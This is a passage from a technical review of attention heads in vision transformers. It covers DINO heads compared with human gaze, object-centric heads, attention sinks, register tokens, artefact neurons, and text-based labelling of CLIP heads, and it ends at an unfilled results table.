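Yamamoto and colleagues gave each head a gaze position by slightly blurring the class token's attention map and taking its highest point. They defined the distance between two viewers, human or artificial, as the median distance between their gaze positions over the whole video. They used the distances between people to build a 32-dimensional space in which viewers with similar gaze lie close together. They then placed the heads in this space and measured how far each was from the typical human viewer.

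At every depth, the DINO heads matched adult gaze much more closely than the supervised heads did. On frames where adults looked at one character's face, heads in the 12-layer DINO networks tended to focus on the same face, while heads in the supervised networks spread their attention over faces, bodies and other areas. A classical saliency model, which predicts gaze from simple cues such as colour and contrast, was a worse match than either. Three recent models trained on human gaze data matched adult gaze about as closely as the adults matched one another.

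On a second set of 200 film clips, which 63 adults had watched, the DINO heads again came close to people for dramas with human actors. The resemblance was weaker for cartoons and weakest for nature films, where the classical saliency model improved.

### How the choice of heads affects the likeness

Yamamoto and colleagues tested only the five DINO heads closest to human gaze, out of 72 in a 12-layer network. They compared these heads with all 27 typically developing adults rather than a selected few. The result therefore shows that DINO networks contain some heads with human-like gaze, but not that a typical head is human-like or that DINO networks attend like people.

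Selecting only the top five heads may also explain part of the effect of depth. These heads became more human-like as the networks grew from 4 to 12 layers, but they make up 21% of the heads in a 4-layer network and only 7% in a 12-layer one. The top five from a larger pool tend to score higher even if the average head is no better. Pool size can't explain the difference between DINO and supervised training, because both kinds of network had the same number of heads.

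Some heads might also have ranked closest to human gaze by luck. But across all heads, distance from human gaze on the first video correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 with distance on the dramas, so a head that was close to human gaze on one set of clips was usually close on the other. Choosing the heads on half of the clips and testing them on the other half would settle the question.

The statistical claim is also weaker than it seems. The 12-layer DINO networks were the only networks that did not differ significantly from typically developing adults (p = 0.10), but failing to find a difference does not show that two groups are the same. The p-value also includes a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies it by the number of comparisons. With at least nine comparisons, the uncorrected value was about 0.01 or lower, which many researchers would report as a difference.

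### Face, figure and background heads

Yamamoto and colleagues then asked whether heads fall into groups. They took the two layers with the most human-like gaze from each of the deeper DINO networks (layers 7 and 8 of the 8-layer networks, and layers 9 and 10 of the 12-layer networks). Six heads per layer and six networks of each depth gave 144 heads. This time they compared whole attention maps instead of their highest points. They measured the distance between two heads as one minus the cosine similarity of their maps, averaged over the video frames.

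Hierarchical clustering begins with every head in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the closest clusters until a single one remains. The result is a tree, and cutting it at different heights gives different numbers of clusters. The researchers calculated 24 indices of clustering quality, and a vote among the indices favoured three clusters:

| Group | Heads | Share | Where the class token attends |
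|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 24 | 17% | Key points of a figure, especially the main character's face |
| G2 | 92 | 64% | Whole figures, with sharp outlines |
| G3 | 28 | 19% | Background, often including edges of walls and ceilings |

The paper rounds the shares to 20%, 60% and 20%. These figures cover four selected layers of DINO networks, not ViTs in general. The same division appeared in example images of animals, where G1 heads attended to the faces of a macaque, a goldfish, a rhinoceros beetle and others.

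G1 heads had the most human-like gaze, but it fell on faces more often than people's does. On three clips with hand-marked faces, their gaze was on a face a median 92% of the time, compared with 65% for typically developing adults. It was on eyes for about the same share of time as the adults' gaze (42% and 43%), but on mouths for much longer (32%, compared with 12%). In a scene with two boys talking, adults looked back and forth between the speakers, while the heads' gaze mostly stayed on the boy whose face looked larger. Without motion, the heads could not detect who was speaking.

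G1 heads also attended to more than faces. In artificial images where one item differed from the rest in colour, size, shape or orientation, they attended to the odd item. So did G2 heads and, for these simple differences, even the background heads. Mehrani and Tsotsos had found that ViTs do not attend to what stands out, but Yamamoto and colleagues point out that the earlier study used supervised models. The two studies also measured different things. Mehrani and Tsotsos examined the output of attention between patches and left out the class token, whereas Yamamoto and colleagues examined only the class token's map, so a single model could show both results.

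It is uncertain why DINO produces face heads. Yamamoto and colleagues checked 1,000 random ImageNet images and estimated that nearly half contain a human or animal face. They speculate that DINO learned to detect faces because a yes-or-no feature is most informative when it is present half the time. The same argument would apply to any other feature that appears in about half of the images.

### Separate kinds or a continuum

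A clustering algorithm will divide almost any set of heads into groups, even if the heads are evenly spread, and most indices of clustering quality only compare divisions into two or more clusters. If these indices favor three clusters, that is evidence that three is better than two or four, but not that the heads come in separate kinds.

The difference between face heads and figure heads could easily be one of degree. If two maps spread their attention evenly over sets of patches $A$ and $B$, their cosine similarity is

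$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

If a figure covers 50 patches and its face covers 10 of them, a head that attends to the face and a head that attends to the whole figure have a similarity of $10/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.45$. A head that covers the face and 12 more patches of the body falls about halfway between them, with a similarity of about 0.67 to the face head and 0.66 to the figure head. If training produced many such heads, a clustering algorithm would still have to put a boundary somewhere among them. A head that attends only to the background has a similarity of 0 to all three and is easier to tell apart, though heads that attend to both figure and background could fall in between.

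A shortage of intermediate heads would show that there are separate kinds, and there is some evidence of one. In layers 9 and 10 of the 12-layer networks, heads form two groups according to their distance from human gaze, and most of the best heads are in the smaller group. However, a head's gaze is taken to be the highest point of its attention map, which can create a gap where none exists. If a head attends slightly more to the face than to the chest, its gaze is on the face, but a small change in the weights moves it to the chest even though the map has hardly changed. A histogram of the distances between whole maps would be more convincing than either the clusters or the gaze positions.

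The choice of video may have influenced the groups. Every clip featured people, so the clustering was most likely to find differences between heads that matter for people and their surroundings. Clustering the same heads on landscapes or crowded shelves might produce different groups. "Face", "figure" and "background" are useful descriptions of where DINO heads attend in pictures of people and animals, but it remains open whether the heads naturally divide into these groups.

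### Objects in the similarity between patches

The evidence so far comes mainly from the class token. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* that this is the wrong place to look for objects. DINO trains the class token to summarise the whole image, so its attention map also picks up context and texture, which dilutes the information about objects. They expected a clearer signal in the relations between patches.

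For each head, they compared every patch with every other patch three times, once using their queries, once their keys and once their values. With $\tilde r$ for vectors scaled to length one,

$$A_r = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\tilde r\,\tilde r^{\top}}{\tau}\right), \qquad r\in\{q,k,v\}$$

and the average of the three matrices describes the head. None of these matrices is an attention map, because a head compares queries with keys and never queries with queries. Patches with similar queries attend to similar places, patches with similar keys receive similar attention, and patches with similar values contribute similar information. Patches of one object may be alike in all three respects without attending to each other.

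The researchers set $\tau$ to 60, which makes the matrices almost flat. Cosines range from −1 to 1, so the largest entry in a row is at most $e^{2/60} \approx 1.03$ times the smallest. The pattern is still visible because they rescale the maps for display. They also invert the maps in their figures to make objects bright. Objects are dark before inversion, which suggests that the method partly detects patches that differ from the majority. It might work less well when an object fills most of the frame.

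To find object-focused heads, Rawlekar and colleagues used k-means to sort all 144 heads of a DINO ViT-B into five clusters, separately for each of 4,000 COCO photographs of everyday scenes. They labelled the cluster with the most last-layer heads "object-centric", because earlier work had found objects in that layer. Many heads in layers 8 to 10 (counting from 0) regularly fell into this cluster, but four of the 12 heads in the last layer rarely did. In an example image, two of those four missed parts of a man and the other two included a lot of background.

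This procedure uses no object outlines, so the label is an assumption. It also favours the last layer by construction, because when that layer's 12 heads are divided among five clusters, the chosen cluster always contains at least three of them. Heads from the layers just before might join it only because tokens change little from one layer to the next. In a larger model with 24 layers, the strongly object-centric heads were even more concentrated at the end, with ten in layer 24, five in layer 23 and one in layer 22.

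The best evidence that the selected heads carry object information comes from object discovery, where a program has to draw a box around an object without any training on boxes. Rawlekar and colleagues started from TokenCut, which links patches with similar last-layer keys and divides the resulting network into foreground and background. They replaced its similarities with those of their selected heads. The score, CorLoc, is the percentage of images where the box has an IoU above 0.5 with a real object's box. For DINOv3 it rose as follows:

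| Heads used | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| All last-layer heads (TokenCut) | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| Selected last-layer heads | 27.5 | 31.4 | 20.5 |
| Selected heads from all layers | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

DINOv2 gained more, for example going from 16.2% to 25.7% on VOC 2007. Most of the improvement for DINOv3 came from heads outside the last layer, which supports the claim that object information is spread over several layers. But the new version also uses queries and values, while TokenCut uses only keys. Comparing the selected heads with an equal number of random heads from the same layers, using the same three similarities, would show how much the selection contributes. Since TokenCut doesn't use the class token's map, these gains don't measure how much that map dilutes object information.

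The clusters look more like a continuum than those of Yamamoto and colleagues. Rawlekar and colleagues chose five clusters because that number gave the lowest Davies–Bouldin score, which compares the spread of the clusters with the distance between their centres. But the score only varied between 1.717 and 1.737 for three to ten clusters, which gives hardly any reason to prefer five. A score of 1.7 means that the combined spread of a cluster and the cluster most similar to it is typically 1.7 times the distance between their centres. Random variation in such long vectors inflates the spread, so the clusters may be more distinct than the score suggests. Membership is also a matter of degree, because a head can be in the object cluster for some photographs and outside it for others.

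The method separates foreground from background, but it can't reliably separate one object from another. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* comes closer to testing whether models can separate objects. The researchers chose one patch on an object, ranked all other patches by their similarity to it, and checked whether patches on the same object ranked above the rest, including those on other objects. DINOv2 did best, followed by MAE and then the original DINO, and two convolutional networks did poorly. Keys and queries worked about equally well, and both worked better than values. Rawlekar and colleagues, by contrast, found that queries were the least useful of the three for selecting heads.

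That study also compared the models with people. In 255 photographs, 72 students judged whether two dots were on the same object. They answered faster when both dots were on one object, and fastest when those dots were also close together, as if attention spread outwards from the first dot. A program that started at one patch and repeatedly added neighbouring patches with similar ViT features predicted these reaction times better than versions built on convolutional networks. But the program did the spreading and used only similarities from the last layer, so the experiment doesn't show that attention spreads through objects in the ViT itself.

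### Attention within and between objects

To tell whether two objects are the same, a model must treat them as separate objects and then compare them. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) used this task to study how attention moves information within and between objects. The images contained simple objects in 16 shapes and 16 colours on a plain background. For models with 16-pixel patches, each object covered exactly four patches. In the easier task, a model had to decide whether two objects matched in both shape and colour. In the harder task, it saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether both pairs showed the same relation, as when the two objects in each pair differ.

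They fine-tuned pretrained ViTs on these tasks, and the CLIP and DINOv2 models reached at least 97% accuracy on new images. They then measured the share of attention from an object's patches that went to patches outside it, ignoring the class token. For each image they took the higher of the objects' values, then averaged these over 1,000 images. A head's score is near 0 if attention from an object's patches stays within the object and near 1 if it goes elsewhere.

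In CLIP, heads that attended within objects dominated the first six layers and were strongest in layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked in layer 6 for the easy task and layer 5 for the hard one. In the hard task, attention between the pairs peaked after attention within them. A person might solve the problem in the same order. In later layers, object patches attended almost entirely to the background, where a few patches may have served as storage.

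The score can't distinguish a head that attends to objects from one that attends strictly to nearby patches. A head that makes every patch attend only to itself gets a perfect 0, whatever the image shows. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 3 by 3 neighbourhood gets 5/9 ≈ 0.56, compared with 0.98 for one that spreads it over the whole image. Early layers contain many local heads, so the within-object stage could partly reflect position. Testing with larger or irregular objects would separate the two explanations, because an object-focused head should attend to distant patches of the same object and skip nearer patches of the background.

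Interventions provide better evidence that the early layers build up descriptions of objects. Lepori and colleagues searched the residual stream for one set of directions that encodes an object's shape and another that encodes its colour. They copied the colour part from an object in another image, left the shape unchanged, and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. This worked for both properties in the first few layers of CLIP and DINOv2, but no better than chance from layer 5 onwards. By then the model had probably used the information or moved it to other tokens.

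The comparison was partly independent of particular shapes and colours. When the researchers inserted sums of colour or shape vectors from two real objects, the model still judged "same" and "different" fairly well. It did worse with averages of such vectors and failed with random vectors. In the hard task, they found one direction for "same" and one for "different". Adding the appropriate direction to a pair's tokens at layer 5 reliably reversed the model's judgement.

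A ViT trained from scratch on the easy task didn't develop the two stages. It had almost no within-object heads and reached only 76.5% accuracy. When Lepori and colleagues added a training term that rewarded attention within objects in early layers and between objects in later layers, accuracy rose to 93.9%. But a different term, which encouraged separate directions for shape and colour without specifying any attention pattern, raised it to 94.6%, so the easy task doesn't require the two-stage pattern. On the hard task, a model trained from scratch stayed near chance with either term alone and reached 94.1% with both.

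DINO, the model with the best-known object maps, showed no clear transition between stages on the hard task. A model can evidently have class-token maps that fit objects well without organising its attention around objects when it has to compare them. None of these experiments removed or altered individual heads, so they don't show which heads compare the objects.

### Three meanings of "object-focused"

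In a photograph of two similar dogs side by side, a head could be object-focused in three senses. It could attend to the dogs, group the patches of each dog, or help the model represent each dog as one object.

A head attends to an object if its attention falls on it. If the class token attends to both dogs and not to the grass, the head meets this definition, even if the model never represents that there are two dogs. The masks of Caron and colleagues and the three groups of Yamamoto and colleagues are evidence of where attention falls. Similarly, the maps of background heads can't show whether a classifier relies on the grass for its answer without an experiment removing those heads.

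Grouping patches by object is harder than matching similar content. In an image of two dogs, a patch on one dog's ear should be linked more strongly to that dog's tail than to the other dog's ear, although the ears look more alike. A head that matches similar content will often get this wrong. Content matching and grouping produce much the same result in photographs of a single animal, so images with several objects of the same kind are needed to tell them apart.

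To represent each dog as one thing, the model has to keep its properties together, for example that the left dog is brown and lying down while the right one is white and standing. Later layers have to use this combination. If the model does both, changing the left dog's colour inside the network should change the model's answers about that dog and no other. Lepori and colleagues' experiments come closest to this standard, but their objects were simple shapes that fitted neatly into four patches, and their models were trained specifically to compare them.

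A model whose attention maps fit objects poorly can still have patch tokens that encode object categories well. Walmer and colleagues averaged the patch tokens inside each hand-drawn object outline in COCO and grouped these averages by similarity. The groups matched the objects' categories best for the supervised model and CLIP, the two models whose class-token attention maps in late layers fit objects worst. Their tokens contained the most information about what an object was, but the models didn't have to find the objects in this test because people had already outlined them.

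## Heads that attend to the class token, registers and artefact patches

In some heads, nearly every token attends to the same few tokens. In the attention map, where each column stands for an attended token, such a head produces bright vertical lines. The bright column may belong to the class token, a register token or a patch. Researchers call a token that attracts attention in this way an attention sink. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, measure its strength as the average share of attention it receives:

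$$\mathrm{sink}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_{is}$$

With 197 tokens and even attention, every token scores about 0.005. A token that receives all the attention scores 1.

A vertical line in an attention map can have different causes. Li and colleagues found vertical lines mostly in higher layers and usually interpreted the attended patches as important for the class, such as the face of a cat. But other lines fall on patches of empty background. Both kinds change position from image to image, so measuring a head's variance across images doesn't distinguish them.

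Patches can also attend to the class token by default. In one head that Li and colleagues studied, each patch attends to the patch below it, and the bottom row, which has nothing below it, attends to the class token. Attention passes information from the attended token to the one attending, so here it passes from the class token to the bottom row. Li and colleagues get this direction wrong when they suggest that information travels down the image row by row and ends at the class token.

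### Sparse repeating patterns

Walmer and colleagues found scattered attention, which they call Sparse Repeating Patterns, in the late layers of their supervised and CLIP models. These patterns are probably a case of such sinks. Both the class token and the patch tokens show them. They are visible in averages over 5,000 images, so the favoured positions must be partly the same across images.

These layers are still useful. When Walmer and colleagues sorted class tokens into 50 groups by similarity, the groups matched the true image classes better with depth in both models. This fits their guess that these layers prepare the final output, but the guess doesn't explain why attention lands on a few apparently meaningless positions.

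### Patches with very large norms

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that the bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps coincided with patch tokens whose vectors were unusually long. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm (length) below 100 at the output, while 2.37% had a norm above 150. These artefact patches began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and appeared only after a third of training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them, but OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and the supervised DeiT-III had them even at Base size. The original DINO did not have them.

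Artefact patches mostly appear where a patch closely resembles its four neighbours, as in a plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what they contain:

| Token | Exact position | ImageNet class | Aircraft model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | – | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Artefact patch | 22.8% | 69.0% | 79.1% |
| Other patch | 41.7% | 65.8% | 17.1% |

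An artefact patch's token holds less information about the patch's location and pixels than other patch tokens do, but often far more about the whole image. When single tokens are used to classify images, artefact tokens are 62 percentage points more accurate than other patch tokens on an aircraft dataset, but only three points more accurate on ImageNet. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information.

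If so, a model with dedicated tokens for this purpose should not need to use patches. Darcet and colleagues retrained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with register tokens, which are learned like the class token and discarded at the output. The artefact patches disappeared from all three models. In a DINOv2 model with one register, a probe on the register identified aircraft 71.1% of the time, close to the 73.3% for artefact patches in the same model without a register. The ordinary patches contained about as much local information as before, so the registers seem to have taken over the artefacts' role without changing much else.

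The models with artefacts match those with sparse repeating patterns fairly well. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found extreme values in a few patch tokens of CLIP and DINOv2 but not of MAE, and Walmer and colleagues saw no sparse repeating patterns in MAE or DINO. Darcet and colleagues also found artefacts more often near the border, and at some positions in the original DINOv2 more than 20% of tokens had a high norm. These differences between positions would still be visible after averaging over many images. However, Walmer and colleagues did not measure norms, so the link between artefacts and the repeating patterns is an inference.

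### The neurons that create artefacts

MLPs appear to create the artefact patches that attention heads read from. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) tracked the largest patch norm through an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and found that it jumped after the MLP in layer 6. The class token began to attend strongly to single patches just afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active on the top artefact patch. The neurons shown as examples were active on all the artefact patches in an image and almost nowhere else.

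To test whether such neurons cause the artefacts, Jiang and colleagues selected the ten neurons up to layer 5 with the highest average activity at artefact positions. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set it to zero everywhere else. The large norm and the attention moved to that patch. They could also arrange artefacts in the shape of a heart. The same edit on random neurons did nothing, even with the high activations copied in. The method also worked in a DINOv2 model, with 45 neurons.

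This mechanism would explain why the patterns repeat across heads and layers. The large vector stays in the residual stream, so every later head receives the same conspicuous token.

Jiang and colleagues then moved the activity to an extra token outside the image, which started as a vector of zeros and was not used in training. The patches lost their artefacts, and OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (without training on its labels) stayed at 71.3%. In DINOv2, probes on the new token and on an artefact patch each classified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, slightly more than a probe on a trained register (83.1%).

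A further experiment confirmed that a patch loses its own content when it becomes an artefact. CLIP often misclassifies a photograph if someone has written the name of another object on it. Moving the artefacts onto the written word reduced the success rate of this attack from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as covering the word did.

### Idling or moving global information

A head with nothing to contribute still has to attend somewhere, and a sink could be a harmless target, as Clark and colleagues suspected of the separator token in BERT. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a theory that the extreme activations are a by-product of heads keeping their changes to the residual stream as small as possible. In Darcet and colleagues' alternative view, heads attend to these tokens to retrieve information about the whole image.

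Splitting the head output into the part from the sink $s$ and the part from all other tokens shows what is at stake:

$$h_i = A_{is}\,W_O v_s + (1-A_{is})\,W_O \bar v_i$$

Here $v_s$ is the sink's value vector and $\bar v_i$ is the average value of the other tokens, weighted by attention. If $v_s$ is zero and token $i$ gives the sink 90% of its attention, the head writes only a tenth of what it would have written without the sink. The sink then only scales down the head's output. If $v_s$ is large and describes the image, the head copies that description to every token that attends to the sink.

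There is also a third possibility, which the choice between idling and global information leaves out. The value could be large but the same for every image, in which case the head adds a fixed bias. Three interventions separate the cases:

| Intervention | Value near zero (idling) | Fixed value (bias) | Value describes the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little effect | Harm | Harm |
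| Set its key and value to their averages over many images | Little effect | Little effect | Harm |
| Remove the sink, so attention goes elsewhere | Harm | Harm | Harm |

The second test has produced the clearest results. Sun and colleagues replaced all register tokens in four DINOv2 models, after every layer, with their averages over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, falling from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest model and staying at 87.0% in the largest. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result for a model without registers. When they set the neurons that produce artefacts in OpenCLIP to zero, which removes the sinks, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. Giving each head a fixed extra key and value, averaged over 1,000 images, restored accuracy to 71.3%.

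So these models need sinks to classify an image, but the sinks don't have to contain anything about that image. Both results concern ImageNet accuracy, and a model might still use global information from sinks for segmentation or depth estimation.

Layer normalisation may partly explain how a probe can find so much global information in tokens that seem to act as constants. Suppose an artefact token has one component of 300 and 767 others of typical size 1, which vary with the image. Leaving aside its learned scaling, normalisation divides them all by about 11, so the large component becomes about 28 and the others about 0.09. Unless the head's matrices ignore the large component, it will dominate the key and value, which will then be nearly the same for every image. Sun and colleagues observed this kind of dominance in a language model. A probe can still recover the small components by giving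 them large weights.

As with position, a probe shows that information is present, but not that any head uses it. The same applies to the claim in *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) that registers contain valuable information beyond what the class token contains. That information is useful for building a classifier on top of the model, whether or not the model itself uses it.

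Fesser and colleagues' results suggest that sinks play different roles in different heads. The team compared the size of each sink's value vector with that of other tokens and measured the stable rank of the head's output, which is close to 1 when all tokens receive the same vector at varying strengths. In the largest DINOv2 model, the sinks formed two groups. Those in the first, mainly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal size, as expected if the heads were idling. Those in the second, mainly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal size, and their heads' outputs had a stable rank near 1, which the team calls broadcasting.

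They tested both groups by intervening on the sinks and measuring the change in the final patch tokens. For the idling group, setting the sink's value to zero had little effect, but replacing it with an ordinary patch's value had a large effect, as did blocking attention to the sink. For the broadcasting group, removing the sink's contribution had a clear effect.

However, a low stable rank shows only that the tokens of one image receive the same vector, and a fixed bias would have the same effect. Replacing a broadcasting sink's value with another sink's value had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. Much of what these sinks write may be common to all of them, so it may be more like a bias than a description of the image. Averaging each broadcasting sink's value over many images would test this directly.

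Gating experiments also provide good evidence that some heads use sinks to idle. When Fesser and colleagues trained models with a gate that lets heads reduce their own output, the idling sinks disappeared and broadcasting sinks became more common. Adding registers changes where sinks occur but doesn't remove the need for them. In DINOv2 with registers, the registers attracted most of the sink attention but still fell into idling and broadcasting groups, with the idling group larger.

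Whether a sink appears also depends on the head. In DINOv2 Large, some heads had a sink on nearly 80% of images while neighbouring heads never had one. In the three models that Fesser and colleagues compared, the main sink was the class token in early layers and patches in deeper layers.

### How sinks hide objects in attention maps

A sink can make an object-focused head look diffuse. Suppose 50% of the class token's attention goes to three artefact patches in the background, 40% to an object that covers 40 patches, and 10% to the other 153 patches. Each artefact patch then gets about 17% and each object patch 1%, so the object is barely visible on a map scaled to its brightest point.

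The usual 60% mask would contain the three artefact patches and ten object patches, so its IoU with the object would be 10/43 ≈ 0.23. Leaving out the artefact patches and rescaling the rest gives the object 80% of the attention. The mask then contains 30 patches, all on the object, and the IoU rises to 0.75, even though the head is unchanged.

This effect may partly explain the poor late-layer masks of Walmer and colleagues' supervised and CLIP models. Recomputing the overlap without the sinks could test this. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) suggests counting a patch as a sink if the class token attends to it more, on average, than to itself. This rule misses some patches with very large norms.

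With registers, the bright background spots disappear and the main objects are easier to see. Object discovery often improves too. Darcet and colleagues tested this with LOST, which finds objects from similarities between patches. Registers raised its CorLoc on VOC 2007 from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III, but lowered it from 38.8% to 37.1% for OpenCLIP. The OpenCLIP test used value vectors, in which the artefacts were barely visible even without registers, as expected if OpenCLIP's heads mostly idle when they attend to artefact patches.

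Cleaner attention maps don't always match objects better. Jiang and colleagues turned the average class-token map of the last layer into masks and compared them with object outlines. Adding their untrained extra token raised OpenCLIP's mean IoU from 34.7 to 40.0, but DINOv2's only from 38.3 to 38.9. The DINOv2 model trained with registers had a lower mean IoU of 33.9, although it labelled more pixels correctly (91.4%, against 87.6% without registers).

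A clean attention map can also hide how little attention the patches receive. Sun and colleagues found that in the last layer of the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the class token gave most of its attention to a single register. A map that shows only the patches omits that register and rescales the rest, so a head can appear to concentrate on a dog while giving the whole image only a small share of its attention.

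## Heads classified by what they contribute to the output

CLIP's training places images and captions in one shared space, so a head's output can be described in words. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) projected the outputs of individual heads into that space and compared them with sentences. They found that some heads mainly contribute information about colour, shape, location or number.

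### The output as a sum

After the last block, the class token is its starting vector $z_0$ plus everything that heads and MLPs have written to it:

$$z = z_0 + \sum_{\ell,k} a^{\ell,k} + \sum_\ell m^\ell$$

Here $a^{\ell,k}$ is what head $k$ in layer $\ell$ adds to the class token, and $m^\ell$ is what that layer's MLP adds. CLIP normalises $z$ and multiplies it by a matrix $P$, which maps it into the space shared with text. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so without the normalisation each head's contribution to the final image representation would be $P a^{\ell,k}$.

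The normalisation complicates this:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \gamma\odot\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $z$. Since $\sigma$ depends on all the terms together, each head's contribution depends partly on the other terms. If removing one head lowered $\sigma$ from 2.0 to 1.6, every other contribution would grow by 25%.

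Gandelsman and colleagues run the model normally, record $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each image, and treat them as constants, which makes the sum exact for that image. They divide the terms with $\mu$ and $\beta$ equally among the attention contributions, which is a convention. Holding $\sigma$ fixed probably does little harm in CLIP, because CLIP compares images with text by cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. A change in $\sigma$ therefore matters only because it changes the weight of everything else relative to the constant $\beta$. The normalisations at the entrance of each layer cause no difficulty, because the sum uses only the layers' outputs.

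### Which layers write to the output directly

To classify a photograph, CLIP encodes a sentence for each class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. Gandelsman and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy this way while replacing selected terms of the sum with their averages over the dataset. They did not change the computation inside the model, so the test measures only direct effects.

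Averaging the contributions of all the MLPs at once lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in a ViT-B/16, from 75.3% to 74.1% in a ViT-L/14 and from 78.0% to 76.3% in a ViT-H/14. Averaging all attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but including those four lowered accuracy drastically. Nearly all the information that reaches the output directly therefore comes from heads in the last four attention layers. The MLPs and early heads may still be essential, because the late heads use their outputs.

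The same sum can be split by token as well as by head. The dot product of a token's contribution with a caption shows how strongly the token supports the caption. Gandelsman and colleagues added up these values over all heads and turned the resulting maps into masks for 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The masks had a mean IoU of 54.5 with the objects, compared with 43.8 for masks from raw attention and 47.5 for the best earlier method they tested. The heads' outputs evidently contain information about an object's location that their attention weights alone do not.

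### Labelling a head with sentences

TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues devised, chooses sentences that account for as much as possible of the variation in a head's contribution across images. It starts from a pool of candidates, in their main experiments 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT, and works as follows:

1. Encode each sentence with CLIP's text encoder and keep only the part of its vector that lies in the space the head writes to.
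2. Take the dot product of each sentence with the head's contribution on each image, and choose the sentence whose dot products vary most between images.
3. Remove the direction of that sentence from all the head's contributions and from all the other sentences.
4. Repeat until the list has the desired length.

Suppose a head outputs two numbers, one for colour and one for shape, and its outputs on four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.9, 0.1) and "round" at (0, 1). Their dot products with the head's outputs have variances of 9, 7.3 and 1, so the algorithm chooses "red" first. Removing that direction leaves "crimson" at (0, 0.1), with a variance of only 0.01, so the algorithm chooses "round" second. Without the removal step, the list would fill with synonyms. The algorithm is greedy (it never revises an earlier choice), so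 it may miss the best combination of sentences.

To check how much these lists capture, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contribution of each head in the last four layers of the ViT-L with its projection onto 60 chosen sentences, and everything else with its average. Accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 72.8%. This is limited evidence for the lists, because a head in this model passes on only 64 numbers. Its output therefore varies in about 64 dimensions, and 60 independent directions cover most of them whatever they mean. Better evidence is that the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60.

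### Colour, shape, location and number

The first few sentences for some heads have an obvious theme, while those for others do not. These examples come from the ViT-L, with layers counted from 0 to 23:

| Layer and head | Among the top five descriptions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 22, head 11 | Charcoal grey; sepia; red | Colours |
| 22, head 1 | Semicircular arch; isosceles triangle; oval | Shapes |
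| 21, head 11 | Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro | Geolocation |
| 22, head 2 | Urban park; home interior; subway station | Locations |
| 23, head 10 | Six subjects; four people; the number fifteen | Counting |
| 21, head 4 | Dogs; a bridge; the letter R | None obvious |
| 20, head 0 | Hungary; futuristic technology; playful siblings | None obvious |

Gandelsman and colleagues also used single heads to search for similar images. In one example, the nearest neighbours according to a colour head were other pictures of black-and-white objects, and a counting head returned pictures with two objects.

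People choose each head's label based on the sentences the algorithm selects, so similar lists can get different labels. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, applied a nearly equivalent algorithm to a CLIP model of the same size and got very similar lists. They called head 11 in layer 22 "grayscale" instead of "colours", and head 10 in layer 23 "numbers" instead of "counting". The second difference matters because counting objects is a different task from recognising digits. Basile and colleagues found that this head stood out on two datasets of digits, so "counting" describes at most part of what it does.

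The labels also depend on the pool of sentences. If it contains no sentence about the property a head tracks, TextSpan returns whatever comes closest, and the list looks incoherent. Having many sentences about one property can make a head look extremely specialised. After seeing their first results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more sentences of the kinds they had noticed, such as colours and letters. The top five descriptions for head 8 in layer 22 are all letters of the alphabet, which is possible only because the pool contains so many letters. A head that tracks a property with only one sentence in the pool could never get such a uniform list.

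Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that a head may also lack a clear label because it doesn't track any coherent property, or because its output only makes sense when combined with those of other heads.

### Removing the heads tied to background

If the location labels are right, removing those heads should make a classifier less dependent on backgrounds. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often misclassifies birds whose background doesn't match their type. Worst-group accuracy, a model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background, measures this weakness.

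They read the TextSpan lists, marked all heads concerned with geographical or other locations, and replaced the direct contributions of those heads with averages. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result:

| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
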